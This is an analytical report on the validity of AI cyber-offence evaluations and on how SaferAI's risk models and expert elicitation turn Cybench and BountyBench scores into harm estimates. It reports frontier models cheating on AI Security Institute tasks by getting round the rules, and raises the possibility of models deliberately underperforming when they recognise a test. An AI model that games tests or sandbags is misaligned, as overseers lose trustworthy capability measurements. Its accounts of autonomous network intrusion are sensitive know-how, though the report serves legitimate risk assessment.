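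Models also take shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each task had clear rules and an intended route to the flag, and all five models tried to get round the rules. A program that checks only the flag would count a successful shortcut as a solution, even if the model never used the skill the task was meant to test. Such a success may still be relevant to risk, since criminals don't follow rules either. But exploiting a weakness in the test software is a different ability from breaking the intended encryption, so an analyst who relied on the score would change the wrong parameter.

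Under-elicitation, which is testing that fails to bring out a model's best performance, has the opposite effect. One cause is poor tools. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen concluded that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". An analyst who had used the original ranking would have treated Mythos as uniquely capable and underestimated what attackers could do with other models.

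A low limit on computing can also make a test score understate a model's ability. AI companies measure a model's work in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. In the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, testers limit models to 2.5 million tokens on each narrow task so that they can compare results over time. The institute allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks and finds that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit most from more tokens, so the low limit also makes progress look slower than it is. Without the limit, however, the best models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate the measure it uses to track progress.

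A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. It might refuse a request that it would accept from a persuasive user, or do worse on purpose. Testers can deal with refusals by switching off the model's safeguards. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out because it looks the same as inability.

If testers have ruled out leaks and shortcuts, a success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it didn't do so with those tools, that budget and those instructions. This is a problem for safety decisions, which often rest on failures. Murray and colleagues also use only two benchmarks, so one testing error can distort many parameters.

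### Models do not solve tasks in order

A model that solves a hard task may still fail at easier ones, so the assumption that it can solve them all does not always hold. For example, a model that solves a Cybench task with a first solve time of 40 minutes may fail at some tasks that human teams solved faster. The AI Security Institute has seen the same pattern in its own tasks, where AI struggles with some that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

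The assumption that a model can solve every task up to its level and none above it causes trouble when an analyst has to place a real model on the scale. For BountyBench, Murray and colleagues number the tasks from easiest to hardest and add up the numbers of the tasks the model solved. They then add 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping just before the sum exceeds the model's total. Suppose a model solves tasks 3, 5 and 14, which add up to 22. The numbers 1 to 6 add up to 21, so the model counts as able to solve the six easiest tasks. In fact it failed four of them, and it solved task 14, which is much harder and should be beyond a model at this level.

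In an extreme case, a model that solved only the hardest of the 47 tasks would count as able to solve the nine easiest. Experts would then estimate the risk from a model with broad but elementary skills, when the real model had a single advanced skill. That skill might be useless to most criminals, or it might be what one group needed. This way of counting could also change the published results considerably. The best agent of 2025 had solved 12.5 per cent of the Detect tasks, but the risk models treated it as able to solve the easiest 14 out of 47, or about 30 per cent.

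The AI Security Institute's "time horizon" is less sensitive to gaps of this kind because it averages over many tasks, so a model can fail at some short ones without changing the estimate much. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with the 2.5-million-token limit. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded this trend.

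The average doesn't show which skills are missing, though, and a step in a risk model may depend on one of them. The human times are also uncertain, because the institute timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

### One success or nine in ten

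Murray and colleagues define "can solve" in two ways. In their questions to experts, a model that can solve a task succeeds more than nine times out of ten and mostly fails at harder tasks. In the network of linked events that combines the experts' answers, a model's level is the hardest task it completes in a single attempt. They do look for evidence that the model solves tasks consistently, but one success is weak evidence of consistency.

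Suppose a benchmark has five equally hard tasks at its top level and a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each. If it tries each task once, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The network would therefore probably put the model at the top level, and the analyst would use estimates that the experts made for a model that hardly ever fails at that level.

The error carries through to the estimated harm. In the invented example from earlier in the report, AI raised the chance of entering a network from 0.25 to 0.35 and expected annual harm from $10 million to $14 million. Suppose the experts gave 0.35 for a reliable model, while the unreliable one would raise the chance only to 0.28. Expected annual harm would then be $11.2 million, so the analyst would report an increase of $4 million when the real increase was $1.2 million.

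How much reliability matters depends on the attack. The table shows what three success rates imply if each attempt is independent of the others.

| Chance of success per attempt | More than nine in ten? | At least one success in five attempts | Success at five different steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | No | 99% | 8% |
| 95% | Yes | Almost 100% | 77% |

A criminal who can search for a flaw on his own computer can easily let the model try again, so a model with a 30 per cent success rate may be nearly as useful to him as a reliable one. Inside a victim's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, so the last column is a better guide. Repeated attempts are also less useful than the table implies if the model fails for the same reason every time. The simplest remedy would be to run every benchmark task many times, record the success rate and ask experts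 about that rate.

### From single puzzles to whole networks

Even a perfectly reliable score on hacking puzzles would not by itself show that a model can carry out a real attack. According to the AI Security Institute, real attacks link dozens of steps across several machines and can take human experts days or weeks. Attackers have to decide what to try next, keep track of what they have learned and recover when something fails.

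Simulated networks test more of this. The institute's network The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If all 32 steps are necessary and about equally hard, these results correspond to success rates of about 98.4 and 96.3 per cent at each step. A difference of about two points per step, which would barely show up on a puzzle benchmark, therefore doubles the rate of complete attacks.

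Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Digital Watch reports two completions in ten for GPT-5.5, and chance could easily produce either result.

The early networks were also easy targets. The AI Security Institute notes that they had no active defenders or defensive tools and that setting off alerts carried no penalty. *AgentCyberRange*, a benchmark paper from June 2026, adds that existing tests of what attackers do after they get in mostly use small networks or fixed attack paths. A route planted by the designers guarantees that the model has a way to reach the target, which an attacker on a real network can't assume.

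### The Zero Energy test

The institute's newest network, Zero Energy, represents a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has stronger defences and no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every run that finished, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts this at 12 runs out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

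The models started on a machine with access to the network but no passwords. They had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The testers gave them only this goal. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks. This is strong evidence that AI models can do more than repeat known attacks.

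The pass rate no longer distinguishes the two Astra models, but cost and time do. The median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These figures could serve as indicators after a test saturates. They also affect the number of attempts in a risk model, because a criminal could afford many more attacks at $168 each than he could by paying a team of specialists. He would still have to find victims and turn access into money.

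A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still have a true success rate of 90 per cent or less. A model with a true rate of 85 per cent would get that result about one time in seven. Testers would need 29 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is above 90 per cent. At the median cost, 29 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would require about $4,900 in model usage, which a government body could afford.

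A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the internet-facing machines. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute therefore treats the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. In the invented example, the result would inform the parameter for spreading through the network but provide very little evidence about entry. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

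Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no staff, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone started looking for them. A 15-hour run would give defenders who were watching a good deal of time to notice something. The testers had also turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Many real organisations are also slow to install updates, so the missing updates may not be very unrealistic.

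The network also had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, which could have made the test harder or easier. An attacker would have fewer people to deceive and fewer neglected machines to exploit, but also less to search through. The institute tells readers to treat the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might all improve it. That is reasonable for the models' ability on this network, but attacks on companies with a security team could still succeed less often than the pass rate.

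The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This matches the risk models of Murray and colleagues, who assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with the safeguards on. Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model could include the chance that an attacker gets round the safeguards as another factor. If a quarter of criminals could do so, a simple calculation would keep a quarter of the estimated uplift. The share would be larger if those criminals were also the most capable ones.

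### What attackers do with the ability

A model's ability increases harm only if attackers use it and it removes an obstacle that was holding them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that researchers too often present benchmark success as direct evidence of risk. They divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, estimating how often it leads to an attack and estimating the consequences. A benchmark identifies a hazard and contributes part of the second estimate. The rest of that estimate depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, allows more of them at once, requires less expertise or helps attackers evade defences.

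The main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though language models write fluent emails and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, which counts attacks independently, recorded a sudden drop after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domains. If losing free domains reduced phishing so much, writing the emails was probably not what limited it.

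Researchers may even have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A benchmark that rewards convincing prose would then give its highest scores to emails these scammers would avoid.

These data are weaker than the argument they support. They cover about the first year of chatbots, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. A count of phishing attacks would also miss any rise in the share that succeed. The models of late 2026 can carry out many steps of an attack by themselves, so we can predict little about what they will do from the finding that email writing was not a bottleneck in 2023.

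The defenders' response also affects external validity. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because finding flaws and writing attack code are easier to speed up than coordinating repairs across a large organisation. In the longer term, they think continuous AI-assisted defence could reverse this advantage. The same model, with the same benchmark score, could therefore give attackers a different chance of success in two years. Murray and colleagues leave new AI-assisted defences out of their first models because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster.

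### Trials with human attackers

A randomised trial comparing how often people break into a realistic network with and without an AI model would make several of these inferences unnecessary. Lukošiūtė and Swanda mention test suites that include similar trials with capture-the-flag challenges. These trials measure how much a model helps a person, but they still have the weakness of isolated puzzles. Zero Energy has the opposite limitation, because the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

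If AI raised the chance of entry from 25 to 35 per cent, as in the invented example, a trial would need about 330 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Few organisations could recruit 660 people with the right level of skill and give each of them several days on a realistic network. A smaller trial could reliably detect only a much larger effect, and analysts might wrongly take the lack of a significant difference as evidence that AI gives no help.

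Autonomous tests can partly replace trials with novices. If a model can take over a network from a one-sentence goal, a novice with the same access and tools could get the same result just by giving it that goal. The model's success rate is therefore a rough lower bound on what the novice could achieve on that network. The inference is weaker for skilled attackers, because they may already have been able to break in without the model. For them, a trial would have to measure how much time the model saves or how many more targets they can attack with it.

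## How experts turn a test score into a probability

A risk model needs numbers such as the chance that an attack step succeeds when criminals use an AI model with a certain benchmark score. Nobody has the records needed to calculate these numbers directly, partly because incident reports give little detail about the attacker's tools. An analyst would need to compare success rates across thousands of attacks, knowing which model each attacker used and how well it scored. Many of the estimates also concern AI models that do not exist yet.

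Researchers therefore turn to expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates from specialists. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. In AI, it partly makes up for weak tests. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call it "a compensatory mechanism for shortcomings in evaluation design" in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 specialists. Their co-author Malcolm Murray is the lead author of several of the risk-modelling papers, so this is an admission from people who rely on the method. They add that experts struggle to give informed estimates without earlier data to calibrate on. That is a serious problem here, because researchers ask experts precisely because they lack data.

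### The IDEA protocol

Murray and his co-authors use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give an answer, see what the others said and then answer again. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions.

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to collect and combine estimates from a group of experts. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates under code names and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts discuss this to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine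 these mathematically, often by averaging them.

For each quantity, the experts give four answers in a fixed order: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within their range. The extremes come first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The organisers use the confidence figure, which must be between 50 and 100 per cent, to put everyone's ranges on the same scale. Suppose an expert thinks an attack step would succeed in 40 per cent of attempts, with a range of 30 to 60 per cent and 60 per cent confidence. To convert this to a range with 80 per cent confidence, Hemming and colleagues would multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, giving about 27 to 67 per cent.

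They recommend leaving out the confidence question when experts estimate the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how sure they are of their own degree of belief. Murray and colleagues do ask the question about probabilities. This seems reasonable if experts think of the probability as a share of many attempts, such as 40 attacks in 100, which someone could in principle count.

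The best evidence for the protocol comes from questions whose answers later became known. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people about future events on the Great Barrier Reef and could check the answers to 13 questions. After discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The typical group's 80 per cent ranges contained the true value 69 per cent of the time before discussion and 77 per cent afterwards. One participant estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish at 60 per survey tow and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, when the true figure was 0.14. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so a panel's credentials are weak evidence that its estimates are right.

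The study had no control group that revised its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from participants reconsidering their answers. The reef is also an easier subject, because participants could look up past surveys. Hemming and colleagues warn that no protocol guarantees accuracy, and suggest testing experts on questions with known answers. A project on an oyster parasite, *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, included 15 such questions and a two-day workshop for 18 experts. A cybersecurity panel could do the same with questions about last year's break-ins, although someone who estimates those well may still misjudge the effect of AI.

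### From a few puzzles to a curve

Murray and colleagues ask experts how likely an attack step is to succeed if a given task is the hardest the model can solve. The experts give estimates for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst plots these and fills in the values between them to make a curve. When a new model comes out, the analyst uses its benchmark result to find its position on the curve and reads off a probability without asking the experts again.

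Murray and colleagues encourage the experts to look beyond the skills the task requires and consider what else a model could do if it could solve this task and all the easier ones. This is sensible because an attacker is unlikely to face that exact puzzle, but it makes each expert's answer depend heavily on how far they think ability on one task carries over to others.

### A pilot on one attack step

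Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the method on a single parameter in March 2025. In their scenario, a cybercrime group sends targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company in the S&P 500. It installs malware, gains administrator privileges, and steals data or money or demands a ransom. The experts estimated the group's chance of success only at the malware step, assuming the phishing had worked. As a baseline, they received an estimate of 25 per cent for this step without AI, made by professional forecasters in another study.

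Murray and colleagues invited twenty specialists in cybersecurity and AI. Eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two more left after an hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but two had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the researchers excluded their answers. This left five complete sets of estimates. One of the participants also co-wrote the paper.

The two-hour workshop took place online. Murray and colleagues chose five Cybench puzzles with some connection to malware and first solve times from 7 to 330 minutes. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise it. They worked in two groups, which separated people from the same organisation. They gave single percentages instead of ranges, so the pilot followed the rounds of the IDEA protocol but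 did not use its four-part question.

The table shows the revised estimates of the five experts who completed the exercise, and the simple average of their answers.

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | First solve time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find text hidden in a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 25.5% | 27% |
| Exploit a memory error in a network program | 42 minutes | 45%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28% | 36% |
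| Get past a filter on Python commands | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| Break out of a restricted Python environment | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| Get past a web application firewall | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success from 25 per cent to between 30 and 35 per cent. A simple calculation gives a similar result. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, leading models of late 2024 reliably solved most Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes. Thirty-two minutes is about 70 per cent of the way from the 7-minute puzzle to the 42-minute one, so the estimate should be about as far from 27 to 36 per cent, or roughly 33 per cent. The researchers drew their curve with a Bayesian method that gives less weight to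 points on which the experts disagree.

They also concluded that a model that saturated Cybench would raise the chance to between 40 and 65 per cent. This result is much weaker, because none of the five final answers for the hardest puzzle fell in that range. Two experts said 38 per cent and the other three said 70 or 75, so the average of 58 per cent is an estimate that none of them held. The result also depends on who happened to stay to the end. The median answer was 70 per cent, but it would have been 38 if the final five had been two experts from Group A and three like-minded ones from Group B. In a risk model that multiplies probabilities, 38 per cent would raise expected harm by about half from the baseline, while 70 per cent would nearly triple it.

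Four Cybench puzzles had longer first solve times than the hardest puzzle in the workshop, three of them in the five-hour range and one of about 24 hours. Murray and colleagues left these out because they had less to do with malware. But a model that saturates Cybench can solve them too, so the experts never estimated the chance of success for such a model. Most of them gave higher estimates for harder puzzles, so they would probably have given this model a higher chance of success than they gave for the firewall puzzle.

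### Why the groups disagreed

Members of both groups found the later puzzles hard. One expert in Group B admitted they could not solve the 244-minute puzzle within four hours, but added that "building LLM tools is still hard" and gave a probability of 33 per cent. An expert in Group A, who did not understand every stage of the solution, found the same puzzle "very impressive" and gave 60 per cent.

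Group A reasoned that many cybercrime groups have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such puzzles would provide the skills they lacked. Its members also thought the hardest puzzles resembled real work. In the last puzzle, the attacker has to get past a web application firewall, which filters the requests that reach a website. One expert had seen fairly good attackers go to great lengths to avoid such firewalls, and estimated 75 per cent. Another thought a large company could plausibly run software like that in the puzzle.

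Group B saw the puzzles as isolated technical problems, whereas making malware work inside a real company requires an attacker to deal with many connected problems at once. The group also thought that few criminals would know how to set up a language model to work effectively. On this view, even a model that could solve the hardest puzzle would help only a little.

All the experts had the same baseline and made the same assumption about which puzzles the AI model could solve, so neither factor can explain why the groups' averages for the last puzzle were more than 30 points apart. Much of the difference must come from the inference gap. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements are meaningful, rather than from having too few.

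However, the existence of the disagreement is more informative than its size, because the groups held separate discussions and their members influenced each other. On the 244-minute puzzle, one Group A expert went from 40 to 55 per cent after two colleagues had said 55 and 60. A Group B expert wrote that the discussion had led them to think more about whether a puzzle resembled a real network and less about how hard it was. The five sets of answers may therefore be closer to two independent opinions than to five.

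Discussion cannot explain all of the difference, though. The groups already differed in their first estimates for the 42-minute puzzle, when they had discussed only the easiest puzzle. Members of Group A gave between 35 and 55 per cent, and members of Group B gave between 25 and 30 per cent.

Murray and colleagues suggest that Group B's estimates could serve as a conservative lower bound. But estimates from two cautious experts can still be too high. For example, if the company's security software reliably caught the malware, a model that helped criminals write it faster might hardly change their chance of success.

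More recent tests support Group A on one point. The best models now solve such puzzles and, given a single instruction, can also take over whole simulated networks with many connected problems. Criminals therefore need much less skill to use a model effectively. But those networks had no security staff, so Group B could still be right that attacks on real companies would succeed much less often.

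### Wording, order and time

Some of the disagreement may have come from the question itself. The experts wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how good the average cybercrime group was at using language models, and how long the group had to complete the step. They also made different assumptions about whether the model could solve the puzzle consistently or only once, and whether it needed several attempts.

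The question also asked about creating malware, while the parameter in the risk model included deploying it. Malware that works on the attacker's computer can still set off the victim's security software, so anyone who considered only writing the malware was estimating the probability of an easier task. One expert in Group A counted this against the AI model, noting that skill at the 42-minute puzzle would not help the malware avoid detection.

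In their later method, Murray and colleagues specify consistent success and give experts as much background information as possible. Hemming and colleagues, however, recommend withholding background information until experts have made their first estimates, because people anchor on the figures they see. The pilot's experts knew the 25 per cent baseline from the start, which may have kept some of their estimates close to it. But without a shared baseline, their disagreements about AI would have been mixed up with disagreements about how skilled criminals already are. For estimates of uplift, the shared baseline is probably worth the risk of anchoring.

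Because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Estimates should rise with difficulty anyway, so the pilot cannot show how much of the increase was due to the order. But two members of Group A gave lower estimates for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one. One of them found the longer puzzle more tedious than creative and pointed out that much had already been written about the technique. Showing each expert the puzzles in a different random order would reduce the effect of the order.

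The lower estimates also cast doubt on first solve time as a measure of how much a model could help an attacker. The fastest human team took about three times as long on the 123-minute puzzle, yet the five experts on average thought a model that could solve it would be no more useful. A curve based on first solve time can therefore rise or fall depending on which puzzles the researchers chose.

The experts also had only fifteen minutes to understand a specialised puzzle, discuss it and estimate its significance for crime. One expert worried that they had overestimated the hardest puzzle because they knew little Java, the programming language it used. The later method gives experts weeks for two rounds of private estimates, with a discussion in between. More time does not seem to remove the disagreement, since Murray and colleagues found in a larger study with nine experts that estimates still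 varied more for harder tasks.

### Whether more puzzles would help

Murray and colleagues conclude that "building more CTFs won't help", referring to capture-the-flag tasks like those in Cybench. They are right about the disagreement in the pilot. The members of Group B had already assumed that the model could solve the puzzle and still expected it to make little difference, so seeing it solve more puzzles like it would not answer their objection.

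New puzzles would still be useful for other purposes. Harder ones could extend the curve for models that have saturated Cybench, and a larger selection would make the curve less sensitive to any one puzzle. But experts would probably disagree even more about how to interpret results on the harder puzzles.

More realistic tasks could reduce the disagreement. One expert in Group A raised their estimate for the firewall puzzle from 60 to 70 per cent, partly because the attacker had no access to the source code and had to deal with several interacting systems. A simulated network has more of these features, and one with active defenders would directly test Group B's claim that puzzle skills do not carry over to messy real attacks.

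Murray and colleagues recommend running uplift trials and combining methods that have different weaknesses. For example, a puzzle score may mislead because the puzzle is too simple, while a trial may mislead because its volunteers are less skilled than real criminals. If both suggest a large effect, neither weakness alone can easily explain both results.

They also want researchers to study why experts disagree. One easy way to do this would be to ask each expert in advance what result would change their estimate. An expert in Group B might agree to raise their estimate from 38 to 60 per cent if a model could take over a network with a security team on duty. Testers could then run that experiment, and it would be harder for the experts to reinterpret the result afterwards. Murray and colleagues hope to do something similar with their risk models by publishing predictions before uplift trials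 take place.

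## Nine models of cyber-attacks driven by two benchmarks

The experts in the pilot estimated the chance of success at one step of one attack. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published risk models of nine whole attacks, the fullest attempt so far to connect benchmark scores to risk. They wrote the models with specialists from universities, security companies and research institutes. Each risk model uses an AI system's scores on Cybench and BountyBench to estimate the expected damage in dollars a year.

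### The scenarios

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues grade attackers by operational capacity (OC), using a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from OC1 to OC5.

| Scenario | Attacker | Typical target |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | OC1: an amateur with up to $1,000 | Small company or regional bank |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2: one to three people with about $10,000 | Clinic, law firm or school |
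| Stealing passwords to sell | OC2 | Small or medium-sized company |
| Flooding a service with traffic | OC3: about ten professionals with up to $1 million | Bank, retailer or telecoms company |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Company with 75 to 250 employees |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Company with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion |
| Sabotage, small utility | OC4: a leading cyber institution | Electricity company with 500,000 customers |
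| Sabotage, large utility | OC4 | Electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers |
| Espionage | OC5: the top cyber unit of a leading state | Missile and aircraft manufacturer |

The two ransomware scenarios are paired, as are the two sabotage scenarios, to test whether AI helps the same attackers take on bigger targets. All nine models measure harm in dollars, so a death during a power cut or the loss of a missile design counts only through its economic cost.

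Murray and colleagues chose attacks that were common, realistic and different from one another, and left out any where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. This saves effort, but readers can't use the number of scenarios with uplift to estimate how often AI helps attackers in general.

### Steps of an attack and levels of AI

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or moving between machines, and the techniques attackers use to achieve each one. Murray and colleagues preferred it to the seven-phase Cyber Kill Chain because its longer list suits both simple and complicated attacks. They decided against mapping every route through one typical network because data are scarce at that level of detail and one network could not represent all the others.

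Each model leaves out the tactics that its attack does not need. The ransomware models, for example, have no step for keeping long-term access to a network, because gangs now often finish within a day. They also have no separate step for avoiding detection, because an attacker who gets caught has already failed at some other step.

Attackers may use the same tactic several times in one attack, but experts give a single probability that covers every use. This shortens the questionnaire but makes each question harder. The models also treat every step as either succeeding or failing. If a gang steals a company's files but cannot encrypt its computers, the attack counts as a failure that does no damage, although the gang could still demand money to keep the files secret.

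The study compares three levels of AI:

- **Baseline.** Attackers have no AI, or only AI that could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the study.
- **Late 2025.** The AI can solve Cybench puzzles with first solve times of up to 43 minutes, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the 14 easiest BountyBench flaws, based on an agent that used OpenAI's o3.
- **Saturation.** The AI can solve the hardest task that the experts considered from each benchmark. For BountyBench this is the hardest of all 47, and for Cybench it is the 38th of 42.

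Because the best models now saturate Cybench, the saturation estimates for every parameter linked to it describe existing models.

### Ransomware against a small company

In the small-company ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people rents its malicious software from a larger criminal group. The gang exploits a flaw in a website or device that is open to the internet, copies the company's files and encrypts its computers. It then demands a ransom for unlocking the computers and keeping the files secret.

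To estimate how many such gangs exist, Murray and colleagues assume that about 700 groups rent ransomware and that 200 of them have around ten members. They assume that 40 per cent of these 200 groups attack companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of the groups that do both get in by exploiting a flaw. This leaves about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40.

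The baseline of 200 attempts per gang a year combines three calculations. A gang of ten probably has time for about 150 attempts. The estimate from records of successful attacks is 350, and the estimate from the steady income needed to keep a gang motivated is 400. These estimates assume that 10 per cent of attempts succeed, but the finished model uses 6.4 per cent. At that rate, they would rise to about 550 and 625, both above the study's upper estimate of 500, so the baseline may be too low.

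A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. About 30 per cent of victims also pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000. Together these come to about $815,000 per successful attack, and multiplying by the expected number of successful attacks gives about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues checked this against outside data. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs do in the model, they would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, recorded $813 million for 2024. The figures are reasonably close, but the check covers only ransoms, while recovery costs make up about 80 per cent of the modelled damage.

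The next table shows the most likely value of each parameter at the three levels. The values with AI come from simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists. Experts did not re-estimate the four steps with a baseline of 85 per cent or more.

| Parameter | Benchmark | Baseline | Late 2025 | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
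| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Exploring the network | None | 85% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Moving between machines | Cybench | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting files | None | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Controlling the attack remotely | None | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Copying the files out | None | 85% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
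| Encrypting the computers | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Number of gangs | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Chance that the victim pays | Cybench | 30% | 34% | 30% |

With late-2025 AI, no parameter rises by much more than a fifth, but because the parameters are multiplied together, expected recovery costs more than double, from about $83 million a year at the baseline to $190 million. At saturation, the costs reach $445 million a year.

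The study calculates its own totals by repeated random sampling. Their most likely value for late-2025 AI is $103 million. This can't be compared with the simple baseline product of $102 million without AI, because the most likely value of a sampled total can be far below the product of the most likely inputs. The sampled totals also vary widely, from $9 million at the 5th percentile to $1.7 billion at the 95th.

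Some of the links between benchmarks and parameters are weak. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the victim's files. They acknowledge that the size of a ransom is probably only weakly related to either benchmark.

### What nine experts estimated

Human experts made estimates for only this ransomware scenario. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and the nine who took part followed the IDEA protocol. Each expert had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten parameters with five tasks each. People with strong forecasting records led an online discussion between rounds. The exercise took about eight weeks and cost roughly $10,000.

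Nine scenarios would cost about $90,000 at that price, a small sum next to the cost of developing a leading AI model. The shortage of willing experts seems to be a bigger obstacle. Nearly four in five of those approached did not take part, and the same nine people would have needed well over a year to work through every scenario in turn.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, while that about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because only the probabilities have an upper limit.

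The experts also disagreed about crime. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to new gangs. LockBit, once the most active ransomware group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known gang. Others thought that new gangs could start on their own with old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts agreed that AI could save gangs a great deal of technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want the extra police attention that more attempts would bring.

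The probability of extortion was among the most disputed. Several experts saw little connection between solving security puzzles and persuading a company to pay. One argument was that older models tended to be good or bad at everything, but developers now train models heavily on technical problems, so a model could become much better at hacking without becoming a better negotiator. If so, benchmark scores could become weaker evidence about extortion over time.

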